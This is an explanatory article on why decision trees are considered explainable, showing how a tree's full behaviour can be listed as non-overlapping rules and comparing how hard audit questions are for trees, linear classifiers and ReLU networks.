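# Why decision trees count as explainable: listing a tree's behaviour over all inputs, and what that is worth in an audit

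## Why most models cannot be checked on every input

A decision tree is a predictive model that applies a series of simple tests to reach an answer. A bank's tree might test whether an applicant already has a loan, then whether the account balance exceeds some threshold, then the applicant's age, and end in "approve" or "deny". People who build such models usually call them explainable or interpretable, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) names them first among models "designed to be easily interpretable". The usual reason is that a person can follow one case from the first test to the answer. Trees also have a stronger property, which is that anyone who has the tree can write out everything it will ever do as a finite list of rules and check the list. Most models in use today can't be checked this way, largely because there are too many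 cases to list.

Any trained model is a function that takes in features and returns an answer. A feature is one item of information about a case, such as an age, a yes/no answer or a word. Training sets the function by adjusting it until its answers fit a collection of past cases. The input space is the set of all combinations of feature values the model could receive, whether or not they ever occur. For a credit model, it includes a nineteen-year-old with nine million in a current account.

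### Counting the inputs

Each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of possible inputs, because every existing combination can be paired with a yes or a no. Ten features give 2^10 = 1,024 inputs, and a hundred give 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30. The times below assume a computer that evaluates the model a billion times a second, which is optimistic for all but very small models.

| What the model receives | Size of the input space | Time to try every input |
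|---|---|---|
| 10 yes/no features | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 yes/no features | 1.1 billion | one second |
| 60 yes/no features | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 100 yes/no features | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |
| 10 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^50 | 3 × 10^33 years |

Ten words is a short question to a chatbot. Faster machines hardly help, since a thousandfold speed-up buys about ten more yes/no features.

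Numerical features also increase the number of possible inputs. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, illustrates decision trees with a credit model that has only three features: whether the customer already holds a personal loan, the balance, and the age. If balances are whole numbers from 0 to 99,999 and ages are whole numbers from 18 to 97, there are 2 × 100,000 × 80 = 16 million possible applicants. A computer could try them all in well under a second. Adding two more features with as many possible values as the balance would increase that time to five years.

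### Testing from outside

So anyone who tests a model of realistic size tests a sample. Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, worked through the consequences for a piece of hardware, a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. The circuit had 2^54 possible inputs. That is a finite number, so why not try them all? At some tens of microseconds each, the run would have taken more than 10,000 years. (At a billion a second it would take about seven months, but a multiplier for 64-bit numbers puts the job out of reach again.)

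In its lifetime the circuit would carry out almost none of the multiplications it was capable of. Dijkstra argued that its users still need every possible multiplication to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones will come up.

If a tester draws 3,000 cases at random from those a model will be used on and finds no errors, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate on such cases is below about one in a thousand. But a model with a low error rate can still have faults that random testing is very unlikely to find. Suppose a model with 100 yes/no features fails whenever 40 particular features take one particular combination of values. The fault affects one input in 2^40, roughly one in a trillion, so a million random tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Yet it affects 2^60 inputs, more than a billion billion.

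Dijkstra concluded that testers cannot convincingly show that a mechanism is correct if they treat it as a black box, observing only its inputs and outputs. Their only hope is to look at its internal structure. *On the reliability of programs*, a lecture that reuses the multiplier example, describes using that structure to argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. For example, a circuit that adds two numbers bit by bit repeats one small unit with three inputs (two bits and a carry). Eight tests cover every input to the unit, and a short argument about how the units are chained shows that every sum is correct. This replaces nearly all the testing with reasoning, but it requires access to the internals, which outside auditors do not always get.

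### Understanding without trying everything

Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), raised the same problem for interpretability, the field that tries to make the workings of models understandable to people. A model's input space grows exponentially with the number of features, which machine-learning researchers call the "curse of dimensionality". They usually worry about it because a model has to learn a function over that enormous space from a limited number of examples. Olah asked how anyone could hope to understand the function without taking an exponential amount of time.

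One answer is to study toy models with so few input dimensions that they are easy to understand fully. Olah says this avoids the problem. Another answer is to examine only the inputs close to a particular one. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's answer, do roughly this, but they don't show how the model behaves on images that look quite different.

Olah favours an answer from ordinary programming. People can understand programs that accept astronomically many inputs because the code is a compact description of the behaviour. For example, they can tell what a line that adds 5 to a number does without running it on every number.

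Olah argues that even the realistic inputs form a very high-dimensional set, at least for images and language. For example, an arbitrary object could enter a photograph from any side and the result would still be a realistic photograph, which alone adds a great many dimensions. Olah was once invested in the objection that understanding a model on realistic inputs might be enough, since most of the input space is junk, such as random pixels or random words. The objection is stronger for a credit model with a handful of features, where realistic applicants might be few enough to go through. Even there, somebody has to decide which applicants are realistic, and people who want to game the model have good reason to submit unusual inputs.

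Whether a compact description helps depends on its form, and neural networks are the difficult case. A neural network turns its features into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed operation, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Training sets the weights, which make up most of the model's parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters.

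A model's parameters are a complete description of it in the sense that anyone who has them can compute its output for any one input, but they are hard to interpret. Olah compares them to a compiled program, where the variable names are gone and the reader must work out what each position in memory stands for. Sharkey and colleagues explain that developers design the training process, not the resulting mechanism, which in almost all cases they do not understand. The network is also hard to divide into useful parts, because single units often respond to several unrelated things and whole layers seem too coarse. Even with a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), researchers worked out only in retrospect that it used a method based on Fourier transforms.

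People disagree about how far this will get. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that fifteen years of well-funded projects produced bursts of excitement but no findings that lasted. Olah is more hopeful, but warns against expecting a short explanation and considers the task at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. On either view, a large network is an opaque model, meaning that a person cannot tell how it behaves just by reading its parameters.

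### Fast problems and slow ones

Even if the reverse engineering succeeded and someone understood every unit, they might still be unable to answer some simple questions about the model. Explaining why requires a little computer science.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if a method takes n² steps, a problem of size 100 takes 10,000 steps, and doubling the size quadruples the work. Trying every combination of n yes/no features takes 2^n steps, so each added feature doubles the work, and 100 features take about 10^30 steps. Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if it has a polynomial-time method.

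For many problems, nobody knows a fast way to find a solution, even though a proposed solution is easy to check. A Sudoku, for example, can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), imagines a Meta employee whose boss wants a group of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy for a computer. But nobody has found a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than going through all possible groups of 300.

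Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent: a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question is whether any such method exists. It remained open in early December 2026, though OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs about a related mathematical question the month before. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the answer is no. There is therefore little reason to expect a method for an NP-hard problem that is fast on every instance. But as Fortnow points out in a Computational Complexity post, even if P differs from NP, existing software could still work well on the problems people care about.

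Satisfiability, one of the problems on Fortnow's list, bears directly on models. A logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not" over 100 yes/no features can be short enough to print on a page. Anyone can read it, and evaluating it for a given applicant is trivial, but deciding whether any possible applicant makes it true is NP-hard. A modest neural network can compute any such formula, with about one unit for each "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether a network ever answers yes is therefore NP-hard too, even for someone who knows exactly what each unit does. Looking inside a model is necessary, on Dijkstra's argument, but the inside must also have a form that makes questions quick to answer.

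### How a decision tree grows from data

A decision tree has a very restricted form. It starts with a test on one feature, and each outcome leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the answer for every input that reaches it. In Marton's credit example, the tree first refuses customers who already have a loan, then those with a balance below 10,354.5. It gives credit to the rest if they are older than 26.5. These three tests and four leaves cover all 16 million applicants.

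The standard procedure, CART (classification and regression trees), derives a tree's tests from past cases with known outcomes. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, a manual page for a popular programming library, describes the steps. CART starts with all the cases in one group. It tries splitting the group in two at each possible threshold of each feature and scores how mixed the outcomes are in the resulting groups. It keeps the split that leaves the outcomes least mixed, then repeats the process within each new group.

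A common score is the Gini impurity. If there are two outcomes and a share p of a group has one of them, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 for a uniform group and 0.5 for an even mix. Suppose a bank has ten past borrowers, of whom five repaid and five defaulted, for an impurity of 0.5. Four of them had another loan, and all four defaulted; of the other six, five repaid. Splitting on the other loan gives one group with impurity 0 and one with 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 ≈ 0.28, for an average, weighted by group size, of about 0.17. Suppose splitting at age 30 gives two groups of five, each mixed three to two, for an average of 0.48. CART splits on the loan because that gives the lower average. The four borrowers with another loan form a uniform group, so their branch ends in a leaf, and the procedure continues with the other six. It stops when the groups are uniform or too small, or when the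 tree reaches the user's depth limit. Each leaf predicts the most common outcome among its training cases.

The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available now without considering what that split makes possible later. This can fail badly. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when two yes/no features differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Splitting on either feature alone leaves both halves as mixed as before, so neither split scores any gain, although a tree that tests both features gets every case right. The alternative is to search for the best tree as a whole, which Hyafil and Rivest showed in 1976 to be NP-hard, according to *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* (2026). *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) reviews later results, including a proof that it is NP-hard even to come within a constant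 factor of the smallest size, even if the builder can look up the right answer for any input. Marton notes that greedy methods such as CART remain the most widely used.

That hardness applies only to building the tree. A greedy tree may be less accurate or larger than necessary, with more leaves to read. But a reader can still follow every path from the first test to a leaf, and there are exactly as many paths as leaves.

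## How a tree's whole behaviour is listed

Because a tree has one path for each leaf, anyone can list its behaviour by following each path and writing down what it requires. For example, an invented benefits office records ten yes/no features of every claim and uses a tree to choose which claims to investigate. The first three features are whether the claimant filed late (x1), whether their address has changed (x2) and whether the office has overpaid them before (x3). The tree flags a late claim if there was also an address change or an earlier overpayment.

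The tree tests x1 first. Claims that arrived on time go straight to a "don't flag" leaf. Late claims go on to x2, where an address change leads to "flag". Those with no address change go on to x3, which leads to "flag" if there was an earlier overpayment and "don't flag" otherwise.

### From paths to rules

The listing procedure is short:

1. Start at the top and follow one branch at each test until you reach a leaf.
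2. Write down the condition attached to each branch you took.
3. If several conditions concern the same feature, merge them into one.
4. Add the leaf's answer, then go back to the last test with an untried branch and carry on from there.

The benefits tree never tests a feature twice on one path, so step 3 changes nothing yet. The other steps give four rules.

| Conditions | Answer | Depth of leaf | Inputs covered, 10 features | Inputs covered, 100 features |
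|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Don't flag | 1 | 512 | 2^99 |
| Late, address changed | Flag | 2 | 256 | 2^98 |
| Late, same address, earlier overpayment | Flag | 3 | 128 | 2^97 |
| Late, same address, no earlier overpayment | Don't flag | 3 | 128 | 2^97 |

Each of these rules is true on its own, unlike the lines of the if-then-else chains that people often use to write trees compactly. skeptric's blog post *Representing Decision Trees on a grid* describes a tree that predicts who survived the Titanic. As a chain, it predicts survival for anyone who was not male, otherwise death for anyone older than 9.5, otherwise death for anyone with more than 2.5 siblings or spouses aboard, and otherwise survival. The second line, read alone, would wrongly cover adult women, so its full rule is "male and older than 9.5". Full rules are longer, but a reader can check each one without remembering the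 others.

Some methods of rule extraction also edit the rules. In *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1987) used the training cases to generalise individual rules and then refine the whole set. The final rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. According to scikit-learn's manual, C4.5, a later tree-building program, drops a condition if the rule becomes more accurate without it, and orders the rules by their accuracy. The edited rules may well be a better model, but they can disagree with the tree, so an auditor who wants to know what the office's tree does needs the unedited list.

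### Why the rules never overlap and leave no gap

The rules cover every possible claim, however odd. Every test has a branch for "yes" and a branch for "no", and the tree is finite, so a claim that starts at the top must reach a leaf. It meets every condition on the path it took, so that leaf's rule applies to it.

No two rules overlap, because the paths to any two leaves start together at the top and split at some test. One rule requires "yes" on that test and the other requires "no", so no claim can satisfy both. In the table, the first and second rules split at x1, and the last two split at x3.

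When each path through a tree is written as a rule, every possible input satisfies exactly one rule, and the list always gives the same answer as the tree. This depends on each test having exactly one branch for each value of its feature. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) formally assumes that every input fits exactly one path and that every path fits at least one input, but points out that some published trees break these assumptions. Some learning tools have produced trees with paths whose conditions contradict one another. This does little harm, since the resulting rules never apply, and a simple program can remove such paths in time proportional to the size of the tree. A missing branch is more serious, because it leaves some inputs without an answer. For example, if a test on colour has branches only for green and dark, the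 tree can't classify something light.

An auditor may also receive a list of rules without the tree. For rules on yes/no features, Filmus, Hirsch and colleagues (2022), in *Irreducible Subcube Partitions*, set out two checks that together settle whether a list covers every input exactly once:

- Two rules are disjoint exactly when they conflict, meaning that some feature must be "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
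- If all the rules are disjoint, they leave no gap exactly when the fractions 1/2^k add up to 1, where k is the number of conditions in each rule.

For the benefits tree, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. If the last rule had been left out, the total would be 7/8, showing the auditor that an eighth of the input space had no rule. A list of 1,000 rules needs about half a million comparisons, to check every pair for overlap, and one sum, which a computer can do quickly. If rules do overlap, the sum doesn't prove that they cover every input. Filmus and colleagues note that deciding whether an arbitrary collection of rules covers everything amounts to solving the satisfiability problem.

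A list can pass both checks without coming from a tree. Filmus and colleagues give an example with three features and five rules: all three "no"; all three "yes"; x2 "no" and x3 "yes"; x1 "yes" and x3 "no"; x1 "no" and x2 "yes". The fractions add up to 1 and every pair of rules conflicts. But no tree has exactly these rules, because the feature a tree tests first appears in all its rules, and no feature appears in all five of these. Trees are therefore a special case of non-overlapping lists, with the advantage that the way they are built guarantees that their rules don't overlap.

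### Counting inputs, and the cost of the list

The input counts in the table follow from the depth of each leaf. Suppose there are n yes/no features and a leaf sits at depth k, with a different feature tested at each step. The path fixes k features and leaves the other n − k free. Each free feature doubles the number of matching inputs, so the leaf covers 2^(n−k) inputs. With ten features, a leaf at depth 1 covers 2^9 = 512 inputs, one at depth 2 covers 256, and one at depth 3 covers 128. The four counts add up to 1,024, which is 2^10, the total number of possible inputs. The two "flag" leaves cover 256 + 128 = 384 of these.

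That makes 37.5% of the possible inputs, but this percentage doesn't measure how many claimants the office will flag. If only one claim in twenty is late, the office will flag at most 5% of claims. Someone has to look at the claims to find the actual figure.

The list has at most one condition for each test on each path, so its length is at most the number of leaves times the depth of the deepest leaf. For the benefits tree, the limit is 4 × 3 = 12 conditions, and the actual total is 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9. The length doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. If the office starts recording 100 features but keeps the same tree, the same four rules, with nine conditions in total, cover all 2^100 inputs, which are far too many to try one at a time.

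A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, each defined by at most d tests, according to *FIRE* (2023), which presents a method for extracting rules from collections of trees. A tree that uses many features may need so many leaves that the list, though still complete, is impractical to read.

### What the list settles at once

Seven of the office's ten features appear in no rule. Suppose one of them, x7, records whether the claimant was born abroad. Two claims that differ only in x7 follow the same path and get the same answer, so x7 can't affect any decision the tree makes. A tester who could only submit claims and look at the answers would need to compare 512 pairs to establish this with ten features, and 2^99 pairs with a hundred. (People born abroad might still change address more often and so attract more flags, which the list can't reveal.)

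A feature can appear in the rules without affecting any answer. CART sometimes splits a group on a feature because one part comes out less mixed, even though both parts have the same most common outcome. The two new leaves then give the same answer, and if the tree tests that feature nowhere else, the feature has no effect on the decisions.

The list also shows whether the tree ever produces a forbidden outcome. Suppose the law forbids the office from flagging a claim filed on time. Two rules end in "flag", and both require the claim to be late, so the tree complies on all 1,024 inputs. Suppose instead that the law forbids flagging anyone the office has not overpaid before. The rule "late, address changed" leads to "flag" and has no condition on overpayments. The violations are therefore the late claims with a changed address and no earlier overpayment, which make up 128 of the 1,024 inputs.

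The same method works for any requirement of the form "never give this answer when these conditions hold". For each rule with the forbidden answer, the checker looks for a condition that contradicts the requirement's conditions. If every such rule has one, the tree meets the requirement. If a rule has none, some inputs satisfy both its conditions and the requirement's, and the tree breaks the requirement on those inputs. The check takes one pass through the list, although some other questions about the same rules are much harder to answer.

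### Numerical features

The proof above still works when a test compares a number with a threshold, because the number is either above the threshold or not. *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time* (He and Little, 2025) defines a decision tree so that each test divides the space into two disjoint parts and the path to a leaf specifies a region.

A path can test the same number several times, and merging combines those tests into one interval. If a path requires an age above 25, then at most 60, then above 40, the merged rule requires only an age above 40 and at most 60. Upadhya and Cohen (2025) explain in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* that trees often return to a feature because its effect on the outcome depends on more than whether its value is high or low. In their toy example with two features, an ordinary tree needs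 six tests and a depth of four, so its longest paths must repeat a feature. After merging, each rule in that tree has at most two intervals, one for each feature.

The resulting region is a box. *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016) gives the example of a leaf with four conditions on three features. One feature must be above a threshold, another must be at or below a threshold, and the third must lie between two thresholds. A region is a rectangle when there are two features and an ordinary box when there are three. When there are more, mathematicians still call it a box, or a "hyper-rectangle".

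To count the inputs in a box, multiply the number of values that each feature may take. Marton's credit tree, with its 16 million possible applicants, gives these four rules:

| Conditions | Answer | Applicants covered |
|---|---|---|
| Has a loan | Refuse | 8,000,000 |
| No loan, balance below 10,354.5 | Refuse | 828,400 |
| No loan, balance above 10,354.5, aged 26 or under | Refuse | 806,805 |
| No loan, balance above 10,354.5, aged 27 or over | Give credit | 6,364,795 |

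If the bank allowed balances with any number of decimal places, there would be infinitely many possible applicants and no one could test them all, but the list would still have four rules.

Boxes fit slanted boundaries poorly. If a bank's real concern is whether repayments exceed a third of income, the boundary between good and bad applicants is a slanted line. He and Little note that trees with one feature per test have to approximate such a line with a staircase, which adds leaves. A tree that can test a weighted sum of several features may need only one test for the whole line. Its rules still cover every input exactly once, but the regions are no longer boxes and each condition is harder to understand.

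### The pieces of a small neural network

Many neural networks also divide their input space into pieces. The units described earlier, which replace negative totals with zero, are called ReLUs (rectified linear units). For any input, each unit is either on, passing its total forward, or off, giving zero. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output is a single linear formula in the features. If the input changes enough to switch a unit on or off, a different formula may apply. Inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units form one piece.

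Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two features, x and y, and six units in two layers. Each unit is either on or off, so there are 2^6 = 64 conceivable patterns, but only seven occur. For example, whenever x is positive and y is larger than x, the same four units are on and the output is −x. The whole network uses only three formulas (0, −x and −y), so a better-organised description could use fewer pieces. The number of pieces also depends on the definition. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use, which give counts from three to seven for this network.

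A tree stores a leaf for every region, so its size limits how many regions it can have. But a network's number of pieces can grow exponentially with its number of units, up to 2^T for T units. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) quotes a formula from earlier work for how many pieces a network of a given shape can reach. By that formula, a network with two features and three layers of ten units can have more than 34,000 pieces, although it has only 261 parameters. A trained network may have fewer, but nobody can tell how many by looking at its parameters.

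Counting the leaves of a tree is trivial, but Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting a network's pieces is #P-hard, the counting equivalent of NP-hard, even with a single layer of units between the features and the output. With two or more such layers, even deciding whether the network computes anything more complicated than one linear formula is NP-hard. Some programs do list the pieces. Several start from one piece and work outwards through its neighbours, which is feasible if there are not too many pieces.

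Anyone who completes such a list can turn the network into a tree. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has a tree with exactly the same behaviour, with a linear formula at each leaf instead of a fixed answer. Finding and storing all the pieces remains difficult. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) did this kind of conversion for networks that choose actions in two simulated control tasks. Their trees grow polynomially with the width of the widest layer, while trees from earlier exact methods could grow exponentially with the width of the layers. The tests in these trees compare weighted sums with thresholds, so the complete list of rules is not a list of boxes.

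A network with very few pieces isn't necessarily easy to read either. A single ReLU can make the same decisions as the whole benefits tree. Its input is 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 2, where each feature is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the claim is flagged if the output is above zero. This unit has two pieces where the tree has four regions, but the reader has to work out which combinations of features push the total above zero. That is easy with three weights, but with a hundred unequal ones there could be billions of billions of such combinations.

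### What the list leaves out

The list describes only the trained tree, which in use is part of a larger system. Another program decides what counts as a change of address. If it treats "12 High St" and "12 High Street" as different addresses, the office will flag people who never moved, and the listed rules won't show the error. The list also omits anything that happens after the tree produces its output, such as a caseworker overriding a flag or a separate program adding more flags.

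The proof also assumed that x1 is either "yes" or "no", but the value may be missing because the office has no record of when a claim arrived. scikit-learn's trees send missing values down whichever branch worked better in training. If the feature had no missing values in training, they go down the branch that received more training cases. In the benefits tree, that branch would probably be "on time", so a claim with no recorded date would never get a flag. An auditor can treat "missing" as a third value and write the first rule as "on time or no date recorded". Every value then has exactly one branch, so the proof holds again.

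The printed list can differ from the tree. By default, scikit-learn's *export_text* function, which prints a tree's rules, shows only the first ten levels and marks where it has cut a branch short. It also rounds thresholds to two decimal places, so a threshold of 0.004 appears as 0.00. Both settings are easy to change, but a reader has to know about them. The library also stores feature values with about seven significant digits, so the tree can treat two balances of around 20 million that differ by one as equal.

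A list also goes out of date when the office retrains the tree on newer claims. The scikit-learn manual warns that small variations in the training data can produce a completely different tree, so the office would need to make and check a new list each time.

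## Which questions a tree answers quickly, and which stay hard

People affected by a tree's decision usually want answers to specific questions rather than its whole list of rules. Suppose the benefits office's tree flags a late claim from someone who has changed address and been overpaid before. The claimant may want to know what would have had to be different to avoid the flag, or which facts were enough to cause it. A lawyer may want to know how many of the possible late claims would also be flagged. Each of these questions has an exact answer, because the rules determine the tree's output on every input. Computing that answer can still take too long, and for trees the time varies greatly from one question to the next.

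### Ranking models by how hard they are to question

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used such questions to compare kinds of model. They imagine a journal that leaves the acceptance of papers to a machine-learning system, and an author who demands an explanation for a rejection. The editor could reply in several ways:

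- The system would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. This reply gives a minimum change, the smallest number of features that someone must alter to change the model's answer.
- The system rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains. This is a sufficient reason, a set of the input's feature values that fixes the answer whatever the other features are.
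- The system accepts only one in 20 of the papers that cite nothing from the journal. This reply requires a count of how many inputs with certain fixed values get a certain answer.

Barceló and colleagues call one kind of model more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first kind. More exactly, the question must belong to some complexity class for the first kind and be hard for a strictly larger class for the second. They use standard assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, about which classes are strictly larger.

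They applied this test to three kinds of model with yes/no features and yes/no answers. The first is a diagram like a tree, except that its branches can merge and share later tests. Any tree with yes/no features that never repeats a test on a path is also a diagram of this kind. The second is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and answers "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. The third is a ReLU neural network.

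| Question | Trees and tree-like diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the minimum change? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

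An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but its solutions are quick to check. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check. #P-complete problems are the counting equivalent of NP-complete ones. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder than an NP-complete one, since it would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in a single step.

Trees do better than neural networks in every row. They do better than linear classifiers on counting but worse on finding the smallest sufficient reason, so neither is better overall. Counting is hard for linear classifiers in general, but Barceló and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast method can always approximate the count closely. Neither result holds for neural networks, under the usual assumptions.

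The paper presents this as a check on whether a formal notion of interpretability agrees with common belief, not as a measure of human understanding. Most definitions of interpretability, it notes, refer to people and are subjective. The paper also acknowledges that the ranking depends on which questions one picks and that it describes the worst case. Caution is also needed because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the model. A tree may need vastly more leaves than a network needs units to do the same job, and a fast method is little help if the tree is too large to store.

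### Finding the minimum change

The tree does not flag a claim that arrived on time, with no change of address and no earlier overpayment. To find the minimum change that would get it flagged, we count how many conditions the claim fails in the rule for each leaf that flags claims. It fails two conditions of "late, address changed" and two of "late, same address, earlier overpayment", so the minimum change is two.

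The scan works because an altered claim gets a flag only if it reaches one of those leaves, which requires meeting every condition in that leaf's rule. Altering only the features that fail a condition takes the fewest changes. With 500 leaves and no path longer than 20 tests, the scan takes at most 10,000 comparisons. It also works for numerical features, where the checker counts the features whose values fall outside the rule's intervals.

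A diagram whose branches merge can have far more paths than tests, so scanning path by path could be slow. Barceló and colleagues instead work up from the bottom, giving each point in the diagram the smallest number of changes needed to reach the other answer from there. A leaf with the other answer gets 0, and a leaf with the current answer gets infinity. Each test gets either the number on the branch the input already takes or one more than the number on the other branch, whichever is smaller. For the claim above, the tests on overpayments and address changes each get 1, and the test on lateness, at the top, gets 2.

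The minimum change treats all features alike, which may not suit the person asking. For example, a claimant whose late claim was flagged because of an earlier overpayment cannot undo the overpayment. An auditor can skip every leaf that would require an impossible change.

For a linear classifier, the fewest changes that would reverse a decision can be found by flipping the features that contribute most to it. In the weighted sum that matches the benefits tree, lateness counts 2, the other two features count 1 each, and a total above 2 leads to a flag. A claim with all three features has a total of 4. Filing on time would lower the total to 2, so that one change is enough to remove the flag. This shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of changing one feature can depend on all the others.

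### Counting with some features fixed

If the lawyer asks how many of the 512 possible late claims the tree flags, the answer is 384, or 75%. Both "flag" rules require lateness, so all 384 inputs they cover are late claims.

In general, the person counting discards each "flag" rule that contradicts the fixed values. If a remaining rule and the fixed values together leave m features free, the rule contributes 2^m inputs. The person can also compare groups of claims this way. For example, the tree flags 128 of the 512 possible claims with no earlier overpayment (25%) and 256 of the 512 with an earlier overpayment (50%).

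This addition works because a tree's rules never overlap. A linear classifier has no ready-made regions to add up. Barceló and colleagues proved that counting inputs for linear classifiers is at least as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, a #P-complete problem.

As Barceló and colleagues note, these shares of the input space equal probabilities if the free features are independent and each value is equally likely. Real claims do not meet these conditions.

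### Facts that settle a decision

The claim from the start of this section was late, with a changed address and an earlier overpayment. "Late and address changed" is a sufficient reason for the flag, and so is "late and earlier overpayment". Checking a proposed reason works like the earlier check for forbidden outcomes. The reason is sufficient if every rule with the other answer conflicts with at least one value in it. "Late and earlier overpayment" conflicts with both no-flag rules, "on time" and "late, same address, no earlier overpayment", so every claim with those two facts is flagged.

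A sufficient reason is irreducible if removing any one of its values would make it insufficient. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to find one. The method starts with all the input's values and goes through them one at a time, permanently removing a value if those left are still sufficient. For the benefits claim, this removes the seven features that the tree never tests and either the address or the overpayment, whichever comes first.

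An irreducible reason may still be longer than necessary. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy tree that separates Cattleya orchids from others using four yes/no features. For one plant, "fragrant flowers and sympodial growth" (growth by new side shoots) is a sufficient reason. "One or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth" is also sufficient, and none of its three values can be dropped.

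The minimum change is easy to find but the smallest sufficient reason is hard, even though both can be worked out from the same lists. There is one list for each rule with the other answer, containing the features on which the input contradicts that rule. The benefits claim gives two lists. One contains only lateness, and the other contains the address and the overpayment. Changing everything on any one list changes the tree's answer, so the minimum change is the shortest list. A sufficient reason has to contradict every rule with the other answer, so it needs at least one feature from every list. This is trivial with two lists, but with hundreds each choice affects the others, because a feature that is a poor choice for one list may appear on fifty more.

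Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for trees. They showed that a fast method for it would also solve a known NP-hard problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a network joined by arrows such that every other point is joined to one in the set.

*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) found the same contrast for trees with numerical features and more than two possible answers. Darwiche and Ji split each feature's range at the tree's thresholds. For example, a tree that classifies flowers compares petal width with 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7, so petal width becomes a feature with four possible values. Their method lists all the shortest sets of features whose change could alter the answer, in time polynomial in the length of the list. But finding even one smallest sufficient reason is hard. Their search method for this was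 quite efficient in their experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to always be efficient.

### Too many reasons to list

A single sufficient reason can also mislead, because there may be many others. Audemard and colleagues proved that one input can have exponentially many smallest reasons. For example, a tree with 61 leaves can have 30 that give the opposite answer to the input's, where the input contradicts each of their rules on exactly two features and no two of these pairs overlap. A smallest reason takes one feature from each pair, so there are 2^30 of them, more than a billion.

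Trees trained on data can also have very many irreducible sufficient reasons for a single classification. Audemard and colleagues found 482,185,073,664 for one image of a handwritten digit. Some of these reasons consisted of very different pixels, so a reader who saw one would learn little about the others.

Audemard and colleagues suggest summarising the reasons instead of listing them. A feature value is necessary if it appears in every irreducible sufficient reason, and relevant if it appears in at least one. For a tree, both sets can be computed in polynomial time, even when there are too many reasons to write out. In the benefits claim, lateness is necessary, the changed address and the earlier overpayment are relevant, and the other seven features are neither. Audemard and colleagues also compute how often each value appears among the reasons, which is harder but was practical in many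 of their tests.

Another option is a compact formula that covers all the reasons together. Darwiche and Ji show how to derive one directly from a tree. For the benefits claim, the formula is "late, and either a changed address or an earlier overpayment". They also repeat an example from earlier work, in which a classifier admits an applicant called Luna to an academic programme. The decision has four sufficient reasons, and all four include coming from a rich home town. Without that, the classifier would have rejected Luna. An auditor who saw only one of the four would not know that the home town was part of every reason.

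### Reasons that usually hold

Sufficient reasons can be long because they must hold for every combination of the other features, however unlikely. Some researchers therefore require the same answer for only a chosen share of those combinations, such as at least 70%. "Late" would then be a sufficient reason for the flag, since the tree flags 75% of possible late claims.

Checking a reason of this kind is easy for a tree because it only takes a count. But Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can find the smallest such reason, whatever fixed share the user chooses. They also proved that finding an irreducible one is hard if the method has to work for any share the user specifies. These results settled two questions that earlier researchers had left open.

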